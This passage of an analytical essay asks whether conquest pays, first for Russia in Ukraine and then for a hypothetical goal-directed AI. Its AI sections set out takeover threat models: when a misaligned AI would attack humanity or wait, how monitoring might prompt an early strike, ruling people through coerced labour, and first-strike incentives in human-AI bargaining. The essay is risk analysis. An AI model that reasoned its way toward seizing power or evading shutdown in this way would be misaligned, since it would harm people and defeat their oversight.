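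The Kremlin expected some sanctions. Russia had built up more than $600 billion in reserves and moved much of them out of dollars. Six days before the invasion, Putin said that the West would impose sanctions whatever Russia did. A government that believes this has less to lose by attacking. Tighter export controls may similarly reduce what China thinks it would lose by attacking Taiwan. But the Kremlin did not expect the West to freeze Russia's reserves. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said a month later that nobody who had tried to predict the sanctions had imagined it.

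How long a government expects a war to last strongly affects how much it expects to lose from sanctions. Suppose that a short war brings mild sanctions costing 1 percent of yearly output, and a long one brings severe sanctions costing 8 percent. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of a long war expects to lose 1.7 percent of output, while one that sees a 60 percent chance expects to lose 5.2 percent, about three times as much. Even if Western governments had made their threats more precise, Moscow would still have expected small losses because it underestimated the Ukrainian army.

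Only a few people took part in the decision to invade, and no record of their discussions is public. Some senior economic officials apparently learned of the invasion only when it began. Historians' accounts of Putin's economic reasoning therefore rest on his speeches, Russia's preparations and inference.

### Four readings of the invasion

In *So long to the capitalist peace*, a 2022 essay for The Critic, Christopher McCallion, a fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities, called the invasion a "real-time refutation" of the theory that economic ties keep the peace. In *Free Trade Can't Bring Peace*, a 2025 article for Project Syndicate, Steil similarly argued that peace allows trade to grow and that Europe's peace had depended on American protection. On this reading, economic ties failed to prevent the invasion because they were never a strong restraint.

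The invasion refutes the view that a state with so much trade would never start a large war, but not Angell's claim that conquest fails to pay, which the evidence from Donetsk and Mariupol favours. Johan Norberg, a Swedish writer on trade, argued in Reason's *Free Trade Still Promotes Peace, Despite Putin's Reckless War* (2022) that the war supports Angell because it left Putin worse off. Norberg thought it would have been much cheaper for Putin to buy Ukraine's steel and aluminium ore than to fight for them.

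A second reading is that the invasion lay outside the argument's scope, since Brooks restricted it to advanced economies. Brooks (2024), *The Trade Truce?*, returned to the subject in Foreign Affairs, with a subtitle about when interdependence "does—and doesn't—promote peace". Norberg also limits the argument, but by the kind of country that attacks. Russia mostly sold oil, gas and metals through state-controlled companies, so it had few independent exporters with the power to object. Most Russian businesses seem to have opposed the war, but their opposition made no difference.

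Brooks limited the theory to the most advanced economies more than twenty years before the invasion, so the restriction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. No state has conquered one of these economies since 1945, and nearly all of them have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. The theory predicts their safety, but their armies and alliances would also explain it.

Copeland's article supports a third reading, in which Moscow misjudged the costs. He says Putin clearly underestimated how fiercely Europe would respond. In a 2022 column, the economist Paul Krugman noted another misjudgement, the assumption that Ukrainians could be persuaded to think of themselves as Russians. There is strong evidence of misjudgement at the start of the war. If that were the whole explanation, Russia should have looked for a way out once it knew the costs, but it is still demanding land that its army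 has failed to take. Putin may still not know how badly the war is going. According to Ynet, Russian negotiators have produced maps showing Ukrainian-held territory as captured, and the army is thought to report fictional gains to the Kremlin. Even a fully informed leader might prefer to go on, because stopping would not bring back the frozen reserves or the dead.

In the fourth reading, leaders who care about security or national unity give little weight to economic loss. Norberg finds this view in Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that a despot can decide on war for trivial reasons because he keeps his palaces while his people suffer. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Putin as regarding Ukraine as part of Russia's historical empire. *The Domestic Political Economy of War*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic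 Research, offers some statistical support. Russian attacks have concentrated on Ukrainian provinces with larger ethnic Russian populations, not those richest in resources. Inside Russia, support for Putin rose sharply in provinces with more ethnic Russians after both 2014 and 2022, while battle deaths fell more heavily on provinces with fewer. The war may therefore have helped Putin politically while others bore most of the loss.

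The pattern of attacks may have another cause, because the provinces with the most ethnic Russians are also close to the Russian border and so easier for its army to reach. Copeland does not separate economics from security as sharply as this reading does. He thinks fear of NATO and imperial ambition came first, but that energy made the matter seem urgent. In 2010 prospectors found an estimated two trillion cubic metres of gas in eastern Ukraine, about five years of the European Union's consumption. If Western companies had developed it, Ukraine could have sold gas to Europe, and Russia would have lost its hold over both. On his account, trade encouraged the invasion by giving Russia both leverage over Europe and a reason to fear losing it.

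Russia's misjudgement and its indifference to economic loss probably both contributed to the war. Misjudgement best explains why Russia attacked with so few preparations for a long war, and indifference best explains why Russia has kept fighting. Indifference is the bigger problem for deterrence, because better information would not change it.

Copeland expected Chinese leaders to conclude from the war that the West would punish an invader, and that sanctions like those on Russia would devastate China's more trade-dependent economy. They may also have noticed that Russia survived. The 19FortyFive column *Can Russia Successfully Occupy Ukraine?* had already argued, citing Liberman, that occupiers usually control and exploit the territory they take. Russia's experience so far supports the claim about control much more than the claim about exploitation.

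### One war and a general tendency

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that trade does not guarantee peace, but a single war is little evidence about whether trade makes war less likely. The best recent estimate of that effect comes from Ling Feng and three co-authors, one of whom summarised the work in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. Countries that trade a lot may be peaceful for other reasons, such as being allies, so the economists looked for changes in trade that politics had not caused. They used the spread of cheap air freight, which helped trade most between countries that were far apart by sea but close by air. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway gained little because ships already linked them directly. Doubling the trade between two countries reduced their chance of armed conflict by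 roughly 30 percent. A second test, based on the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, gave the same result.

With an effect of that size, wars between trading partners would still be common. Suppose two hostile neighbours have a 2 percent chance of conflict each year, and doubling their trade lowers it to 1.4 percent. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one conflict falls from 33 to 25 percent. A conflict would be only about 1.3 times as likely if trade had no effect, so seeing one is weak evidence that trade doesn't deter conflict.

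The estimate covers all kinds of armed clashes, most of them much smaller than the war in Ukraine, and it measures trade in general, not the value of captured territory. It also fits this case only loosely because most trade between Russia and Ukraine ended after Russia seized Crimea. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2012 but only about 5 percent in 2021. The trade that Russia put at risk in 2022 was mainly with the rest of Europe, which it was not attacking.

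## Whether a capable AI would need human skills

Russia can still feed, heat and arm itself after losing much of its trade with Europe, but an artificial intelligence that lost all human help today would stop running as soon as its power supply failed. If a future AI had its own goals, competed with people for resources and was strong enough to fight them, it would be in the position of a conquering state, and what it gained by winning would depend on what people did afterwards. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence comes from forecasts and simple models and is weaker than the evidence from real occupations.

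### An AI in the conqueror's place

The first premise, that output falls steeply when people stop cooperating, applies even more to an AI than to a state. A state that conquers a useless territory can withdraw and still have its own economy. An AI has no separate economy to return to, because the power stations, chip plants and repair crews that keep it running belong to the economy it would be seizing. If they stopped, it would lose the ability to run, as well as any income.

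The second premise, that a conqueror can neither force workers to cooperate nor replace them, is weaker for an AI. Russia can fill posts in occupied Ukraine only with people it already has. An AI that could do an engineer's job could run as many copies of itself as the available chips allowed. It could also watch every worker all the time, which no secret police has managed.

The third premise, that the conqueror loses access to the outside world, holds only if the conquest is partial. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to an AI that had seized one country. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside suppliers to lose, and only the people under its rule could still refuse to work for it.

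The fourth premise is that the attacker knows the costs and cares about them. An AI would probably have no equivalent of Moscow's claim to historic lands, but it might still misjudge the war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein who wrote about Taiwan) argues that AIs and humans would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Nobody can measure an AI's abilities precisely, and the two sides would have no earlier wars between them to learn from. Moscow misjudged the Ukrainian army despite having far more evidence.

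### Self-sufficient AI

These premises matter only while an AI needs people. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed that term for a population of AI systems, together with the machines, energy and factories that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Such an AI population could at first grow without new machines by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later it would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them, and build the data centres and power stations for the new chips. Meanwhile, robots would have to repair whatever broke.

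Self-sufficiency depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run power stations but humans still ran them, it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between capability and adoption to be short because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

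Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Later in 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between her and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the newsletter Understanding AI. Their estimates of when AI will be self-sufficient differ by decades. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

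Lee's main reason was that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. The robots needed no major breakthrough, so he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. A humanoid robot is much harder to build, because human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He expects that producing 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair will take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities.

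Cotra thinks control software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better AI could use robots that already exist, and forecasters could extrapolate production as they do for solar panels. If makers build 10,000 usable robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have built about a million after seven years, 10 million after ten, and 100 million by the fourteenth. Her ten-year forecast is plausible if an AI population needs a few million bodies, but difficult if it needs a hundred million. It also requires robots that last. If each one broke down for good after a week, reaching the same number of working robots would take six or seven more years of doubling.

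### If the chip engineers vanished

Lee also doubted that AIs would have the necessary knowledge. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

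Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, because automating the work of a Taiwanese technician is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was unsure how profitable it would be to automate more of the work in chip plants. He suspected that they had already automated most of their routine tasks, leaving repair work and rare expertise. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips was outrunning TSMC's capacity, so anything that let more plants open would be profitable. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised a harder problem. Chips depend on thousands of components and materials from other industries, many of which have less reason to automate. Cotra's answer was robots general enough to do almost any physical job, which nobody has yet built.

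Human experience partly supports both positions. Most people who copied a technology without its experts eventually succeeded, as Cotra's second reply implies, but only after a delay. Delay would be more dangerous to an AI than it was to the Soviet aircraft industry, because an AI's hardware wears out. The research group AI Impacts estimates that specialised AI chips last about five to seven years. If an AI's chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would have failed after three years and all of them after six. An AI that needed a decade to restart chipmaking would have to slow its chips, stockpile spares or run far fewer copies of itself.

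### Skill and labour

Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, in which an AI directs a small number of unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Such an AI would still need human labour but no longer human skill. Lee agreed that this milestone could be reached a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

| Stage | What the AI needs from people | Who could hurt it by refusing |
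|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | Specialists and ordinary workers | A few thousand specialists, or many ordinary workers |
| AI that directs unskilled people | Ordinary workers | Only a large number of people acting together |
| Self-sufficient AI | Nothing | Nobody |

The middle stage removes most of what makes a knowledge economy hard to capture. The engineers in the earlier bargaining example received a share of the output because the factory depended on their knowledge. If an AI supplies that knowledge, almost anybody can replace a worker who walks out, so no single worker has much bargaining power. Supervision also becomes easier, because an AI that told a worker which bolt to turn could check through his camera whether he had turned it. The work would be closer to gang labour on a plantation, which people can be made to do under threat of punishment.

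People could still refuse together, and Lee hoped they would not put up with such an arrangement, but Liberman's evidence on ruthless occupiers is discouraging.

The number of people an AI would need also matters. Cotra guessed that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she imagined that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thought thousands was far too few, because the last 1 percent of each job, which machines cannot do, is scattered around the world. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra wants researchers to map how many people AI production needs and track the number over time. She said a takeover would be much easier to imagine once a few hundred or thousand coerced people or willing defectors were enough.

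### Killing people and ruling them

AI Impacts pointed to AI's dependence on human skills in its reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had suggested in 2022 that a superior AI might kill everyone on Earth in the same second. It argued that an AI that did this would probably destroy itself, because engineers keep the electricity grid running and hold much of the knowledge of chipmaking in their heads. The AI might be able to learn these skills, but it would be risking its future on them unless it had tested them all. People could notice those tests far more easily than they could notice an AI lying about its goals.

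The argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals and so needs to survive. Whether such an AI does better to attack now or wait depends on what people would do in the meantime. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of surviving alone if it kills everyone now. If it has a 70 percent chance of finishing its tests before people shut it down, it does better to wait. If people are likely to find out and that chance is only 30 percent, it does better to attack at once. Good monitoring could therefore lead the AI to attack early instead of waiting, unless people could also stop an early attack.

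The tests may not look suspicious either. If Cotra is right that companies will automate their factories as fast as they can, the companies will do the testing themselves and publish the results. One commenter on the post complained that it did not approach the problem from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious ways to reduce the difficulties.

An AI need not kill people to defeat them. Cotra pointed out that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. AI Impacts considered this too, and replied that an AI would find it much harder to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a small, chosen group. That is true while the skills are spread among many people in many countries, but much less true once an AI can direct unskilled workers. Dependence on people is therefore a much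 stronger reason for an AI not to exterminate them than not to rule them.

### Thompson's three cases

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) uses economists' models of bandits and dictators to study how a ruling AI would treat people. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys its zinc. He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, and finds three situations in which it still holds back.

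In the first, several AIs control different areas, and people can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can seize everything once and gain S, after which it gets only a small amount, s, in every later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, in every period, and people will stay. It does better to be moderate if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ is the value of income one period from now relative to the same income today, and lies between 0 and 1. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5. This case is a version of the flight of skilled people, and it also depends on having somewhere better to go.

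In the second case a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing, and the AI's later income falls. Thompson takes this from Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who have an "encompassing interest" in the output they tax. He expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal by some safety researchers to stop AIs seeking power by designing them to care only about the short term, because a powerful AI of that kind would have more reason to take everything at once.

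Thompson thinks the second case also covers slavery. A patient owner would give slaves food, health care and education if that increased what they produced, and he thinks this would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". That protection is weak, because plantation owners also had a lasting interest in their slaves' output and still whipped them. An AI that needs human skill would have more reason to treat people well than one that needs only their manual labor.

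The third case is the hardest, because the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in the future of the territory. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. People keep their side of the deal, because if they did not, the AI would take the little they had. The AI pays in advance if

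β ≥ I / E

E is the value to the AI of buying the zinc, I is what it gets by ignoring people and using its time and machines elsewhere, and β is the value of a delayed delivery relative to one today. In an example with invented figures and E fixed at 10, the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI learns to manage without people.

| What the AI gets without people (I) | Lowest β at which it pays in advance |
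|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | it never pays |

In the last row, the AI does as well alone as it can by trading. A self-sufficient AI would be close to that row, so the argument meant to hold against the strongest AI fails against one that no longer needs human output. Thompson accepts that such an AI would have little reason to trade or steal, and suggests that people could bribe it to avoid harming them by accident, such as by polluting. He adds that the greater the harm, the greater people's incentive to find a way to pay, but that incentive does not give them anything the AI wants.

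The third case makes two further assumptions that real occupiers have broken. It treats humanity as one player that can decide to produce only for subsistence, but each person would be tempted to produce more for a reward. It also assumes the AI can steal what people have made but cannot force them to make more, although a conqueror with prisons can.

### Gains from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor, reach a similar conclusion about weaker AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are very roughly at the human level. People cannot reliably control such AIs, but the AIs cannot be sure of winning a war. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to be wrong. Each side therefore does best by attacking first. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the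 attacker, a war that both sides start is worth 1,000 to each, and leaving each other alone is worth 3,000 to each.

One proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Each small trade would then have a payoff of 3 for each side. After 1,667 trades, each side's total would pass the 5,000 it could get by attacking, so both do better by trading for a long time.

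Trade can deter an AI from conquest only if people have something to sell it. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AIs became better at every task. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

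The result depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein write that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Their argument gives an AI that no longer needs human skill a reason to trade with people, as long as it gives up less by using human labour than by diverting its own chips.

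### A dependence that ends

A state may expect to depend on foreign suppliers for decades, but an AI and the people it depends on may both expect its dependence to end, perhaps soon. The objection is that such dependence only postpones conflict, or may even hasten it.

Goldstein's paper on war uses a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources or fight over it. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the pot, each expects 40 percent from fighting, so any division that gives both more than that is better than war. This reasoning fails when one side is growing stronger and cannot commit to honouring today's division later.

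Suppose the pot is worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. A war now would give people half of the 800 that survives, or 400. If they keep the peace, the AI's chance of winning a later war rises to 90 percent. By fighting then, the AI could expect 648 of the 900, and people could expect 72. If the two sides avoided that war and split the remaining 180 equally, people would get 162 of the later pot. Even if the AI also gave them all 100 this year, they would have only 262, so they would do better to fight now. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Goldstein notes that a productive trading relationship can make a rising power more content with existing terms. In this example, trade would have to raise the later pot by almost a third before people preferred peace.

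Salib and Goldstein's model has the same weakness. They say in a footnote that cooperation emerges only if the series of trades has no fixed end. If both sides knew which trade was the last, each would attack just before it, so each would attack a little earlier, and so on back to the start. They also say that if the sides prefer early gains, cooperation would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for less than the one before, the total value of future trades is limited, and if the sides are impatient enough, no number of trades will sustain cooperation.

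Peace is less fragile if the date when an AI will stop needing people is uncertain than if it is known. Suppose that people trade with an AI once a day, and that each day there is a small chance that it stops needing them and attacks successfully. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, people do better to go on trading as long as that chance is below about 20 percent a year. If the chance is the same every year, Cotra's forecast amounts to roughly 7 percent a year and Lee's to a little over 1 percent, so peace would hold on either forecast. If a successful attack were worth 20,000 instead of 5,000, the limit would be about 5 percent, and someone who believed Cotra would attack while someone who believed Lee would go on trading. The payoffs are invented, so none of these limits is a prediction. But whether peace holds can depend on how long people expect the AI to need them, and well-informed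 people disagree about that by a factor of five.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of the objection. They write that, in the worst case, rights for AIs would only delay a conflict that would otherwise have come at once. They also acknowledge that an AI could use the wealth it earned from trade to become strong enough to win. They think this is unlikely because an AI would have to become extremely powerful before war did it almost no harm and trade brought it almost no benefit. However, trade could stop benefiting an AI much even if the AI were not extraordinarily intelligent. It might need only enough reliable robots, which companies are already trying to build for commercial reasons.

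The objection is right that temporary dependence cannot keep people safe permanently. It can still help, because people can do things during the delay that they could not do after an early war. Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth, which would slow the shift in power that makes a bargain hard to trust. People could also reserve some essential jobs for humans, although any company that did so would give up savings that its competitors could take.

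Threatening to exploit an AI's dependence on people is riskier. An AI that expected to run out of electricity might act while it still had some, as Japan did with its oil after the 1941 embargo. If Lee is right about the order of events, human skill would stop giving people leverage a decade or more before human labour did. In the years between, a small group of experts could not restrain an AI by refusing to work.

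## AI that learns tacit knowledge

AI could replace human experts only if it had learned what they know, including what they have never written down. A conqueror would need such an AI to replace engineers who had fled. Once a machine has learned to do an expert's work, its owner can copy what it has learned.

### Knowledge that can change owners

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson applied the theory of ownership to information in 1994 and extended the argument to AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He writes that for most of history, people kept the most valuable knowledge in their heads, and no one could know enough to run even a medium-sized business alone. Businesses therefore needed many people with different knowledge, which spread economic and political power among them. Digital knowledge has no such limit, because one owner can buy, copy and combine it.

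Brynjolfsson distinguishes AI that helps people do new things, which leaves them indispensable, from AI that does their existing work. The second kind weakens their bargaining position even if it makes the economy richer. He calls the result a trap because people who are no longer needed have no way to demand a larger share of the wealth.

The earlier bargaining example shows how this would help a conqueror. The factory produces 100 with its engineers and 30 without them. Suppose the owner installs an AI that raises output without the engineers, and the two sides divide the output by the same rule as before.

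| Output without the engineers | Owner gets, if the engineers have no other job | Owner gets, if they have a job abroad worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (no AI) | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 80 | 60, and the engineers leave |
| 90 | 95 | 90, and the engineers leave |

Without AI, the owner loses 30 if the engineers can go abroad. With the best AI in the table, the owner loses only 5, so a conqueror would have little reason to guard the border. The table does not include the cost of the AI.

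Samsung's chip plants are a current example of this bargaining. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) linked the company's plan for plants without workers to an expensive dispute over bonuses. Chipmakers have other reasons to automate, such as raising productivity and preserving know-how that they lose when engineers retire.

AI can learn an expert's skill from records of the expert's work, from videos of physical work, or by trial and error.

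### Learning from records of experts

Programmers could once automate only work that somebody could describe as a set of rules, which left out whatever experts could not put into words. Machine learning removes the need for such a description. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the model predicts the next word of real text well. A company can then continue the training on its own records, such as past conversations with customers, so that the model's replies resemble those of its staff without anyone having to explain what makes a reply good.

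*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) measured the effect of an AI assistant at a large American company that sells business software. The company's support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small businesses by chat. The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It learned from past chats labelled with their outcomes, and its makers gave extra weight to chats by the best performers. It suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore.

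The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because its budget was limited and only two people could train the staff. The economists could therefore compare people who had just received it with colleagues who had not. Their data covered 5,172 staff, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent among the less skilled and less experienced. People with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as people with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled worked slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

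Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that weaker staff began to write more like the best ones. When software failures cut off the suggestions, people who had used them still solved more problems per hour than before they had the assistant. This is what one would expect if the AI had learned some of the best performers' habits and taught them to others. The assistant also improved the staff's English, which GPT-3 had learned elsewhere, and this may explain part of the gain. Managers chose who received the assistant first, but a small pilot that chose people at random gave similar results.

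A larger randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service staff, all with less than a year's experience. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and staff used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2 percent and the length of a chat by 1.1 percent, and customers gave slightly better ratings. But just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of staff with the best earlier ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back, apparently because the tool disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

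In both studies the clearest gain was in speed. The American staff solved 82 percent of problems before the assistant was introduced, and the later rise of 1.3 percentage points could have been due to chance. The AI helped beginners catch up, but neither study suggests that it had learned more than the best workers knew.

### AI in chip plants

South Korean chipmakers are trying to record their engineers' know-how. According to Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026), the memory-chip maker SK hynix has built an assistant for new engineers from its senior engineers' experience, old technical documents, process recipes and troubleshooting manuals. Its parent group is testing a "master craftsman" AI in its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery businesses. The project records veterans' decisions, along with the sensor readings and alarms they were responding to, instead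 of asking them to write down what they know. A veteran may stop production in one situation and only keep watching in another that looks the same, and the AI has to learn to tell the two apart. The group hopes eventually to let anyone use this knowledge, but it was still checking the system in February 2026.

The companies report large savings. According to an SK hynix vice president in The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, the company has cut time spent on equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that Intel found signs of equipment trouble 30 percent faster after eight months with AI agents, and saved about $7.5 million a year in a single case. These are industry figures, and none of the reports describes a comparison with similar plants that did not use AI.

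A conference abstract published by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, explains why progress is uneven. Most machine-learning models in chip plants cover one step or a short series of steps, and a model that works for one generation of chips does not carry over to the next. General-purpose AI agents can write software to analyse a plant's data, but they lack knowledge of how the plant works.

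Maintenance is further behind. Samsung set up a team in September 2026 to develop robots for it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The work is at an early stage because parts are in different places on each machine, so Samsung must first standardize the procedures. Its rivals SK hynix and Micron are also preparing for such robots, and all three companies want robots from any maker to be able to use the same chargers (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*).

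Cotra was therefore right to expect that companies would try to teach AI what chip engineers know. But so far the AI advises engineers who are still at work, and nobody has tested whether it could restart a plant without them, as it would have to in Lee's thought experiment.

### Filming people at work

Text and sensor readings contain little about how to use one's hands. Robotics companies therefore buy video of people working, shot with head-mounted cameras, which shows roughly what a robot would see. According to The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried*, reviewers then go through the video frame by frame, marking hand positions, points of contact and small actions such as "pick screw" or "align panel". A model learns from this to connect the images and a written instruction with the right movement.

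India is one of the main sources of film used to teach robots manual skills. In The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’*, technician Ashish Narayan describes wearing a camera for whole shifts at a Nagpur textile factory. It recorded how he adjusted a loom's tension and eased his grip to protect the thread while fixing a jammed machine. Managers told the workers only that the recording would "improve operations". The newspaper cites an investment firm's estimate that robotics laboratories need between 100 million and 1 billion hours of such film over the next two to three years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a year's work for 50,000 to 500,000 people.

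Many of the workers have little say in being filmed. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month, learned from a reporter what the camera was for, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Others at the same factory knew the purpose and earned about $2.60 an hour for recording. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads* reports that workers in six factories examined by The Guardian received no separate payment for films later sold to technology firms. Some of the films also went into reports that ranked workers and estimated their idle time.

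This matters for conquest because a factory can record a skill without the worker's help or even understanding. Workers who do their jobs properly in front of a camera cannot hold the skill back. They could deliberately work badly, but under an occupier that would be as risky as any other sabotage.

Video leaves out much of the tacit knowledge in manual work, including how hard a hand is pressing. An employee of a data company told NPR that a robot that has learned to grip steel plates may crush a ceramic one. Gloves that sense touch can measure pressure, but few recordings include touch data. *RoboCap IKEA 500*, a July 2026 collection of 494 recordings of one furniture-assembly task, has eight video streams for each recording but touch data for only two recordings.

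The humanoid robots now in factories mostly do simpler work. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, they carry bins, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. Cost is another obstacle in countries with low wages. The head of the company that films workers in Karur told NPR that he expects robots to be more expensive than people there.

### Learning by trial and error

An AI can learn a skill without copying an expert. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and soon beat the strongest existing program. Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who thought such a system was superior "because it hasn't learned from humans". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a language model that first learned from human text, then became much better at mathematics and programming by attempting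 problems and being rewarded for correct answers.

This method could make captured experts unnecessary, since the AI would find its own way of doing the job. The method needs many attempts and a quick, reliable check on each one. If a program needs 10,000 attempts and each takes a minute, one computer can finish in a week. An advanced chip plant that tried 100 variations at a time would need 25 years for the same number of attempts, because each wafer takes about three months.

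Engineers in real plants can measure a wafer after individual steps, without waiting for the finished chip. SK hynix also plans to use a computer simulation to test ways of running its plant, but a simulation includes only effects that someone has understood or measured. Learning by trial and error is therefore most promising for tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks on which an occupier could most easily judge engineers.

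Robots can combine all this with human examples. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry in real homes. They had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, and from their own attempts. These tasks need some dexterity, but a badly folded shirt costs much less than a ruined wafer, so the robots' mistakes during training mattered less.

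### Beginners with an AI adviser

Even if robots cannot do skilled manual work, AI might teach it to people who have never done it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly students, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

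Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a small harm, to 2.62, a large gain. People with AI also got further through most of the steps.

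The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 69 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, though even this difference could be chance. It is perhaps more surprising that so many succeeded without AI, because biologists usually learn this skill from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The scientists Collins studied had to visit a laboratory to see how a working laser was put together, and video may now replace some of those visits.

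By the end, people with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week. Newer models and more practiced users may do better, but these results suggest that in mid-2025 an occupier could not have replaced its laboratory staff by giving beginners a chatbot.

### One expert, many copies

Most experts can help only a few people at a time, so their hours limit how much a firm that relies on unwritten knowledge can do. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable staff, who pass the problems they cannot solve to the experts. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to an economic model of such firms. They argue that AI stores what it learns from examples in its parameters, which makes tacit knowledge "codifiable to machines but not humans". A firm can then run as many copies of the AI as its chips allow.

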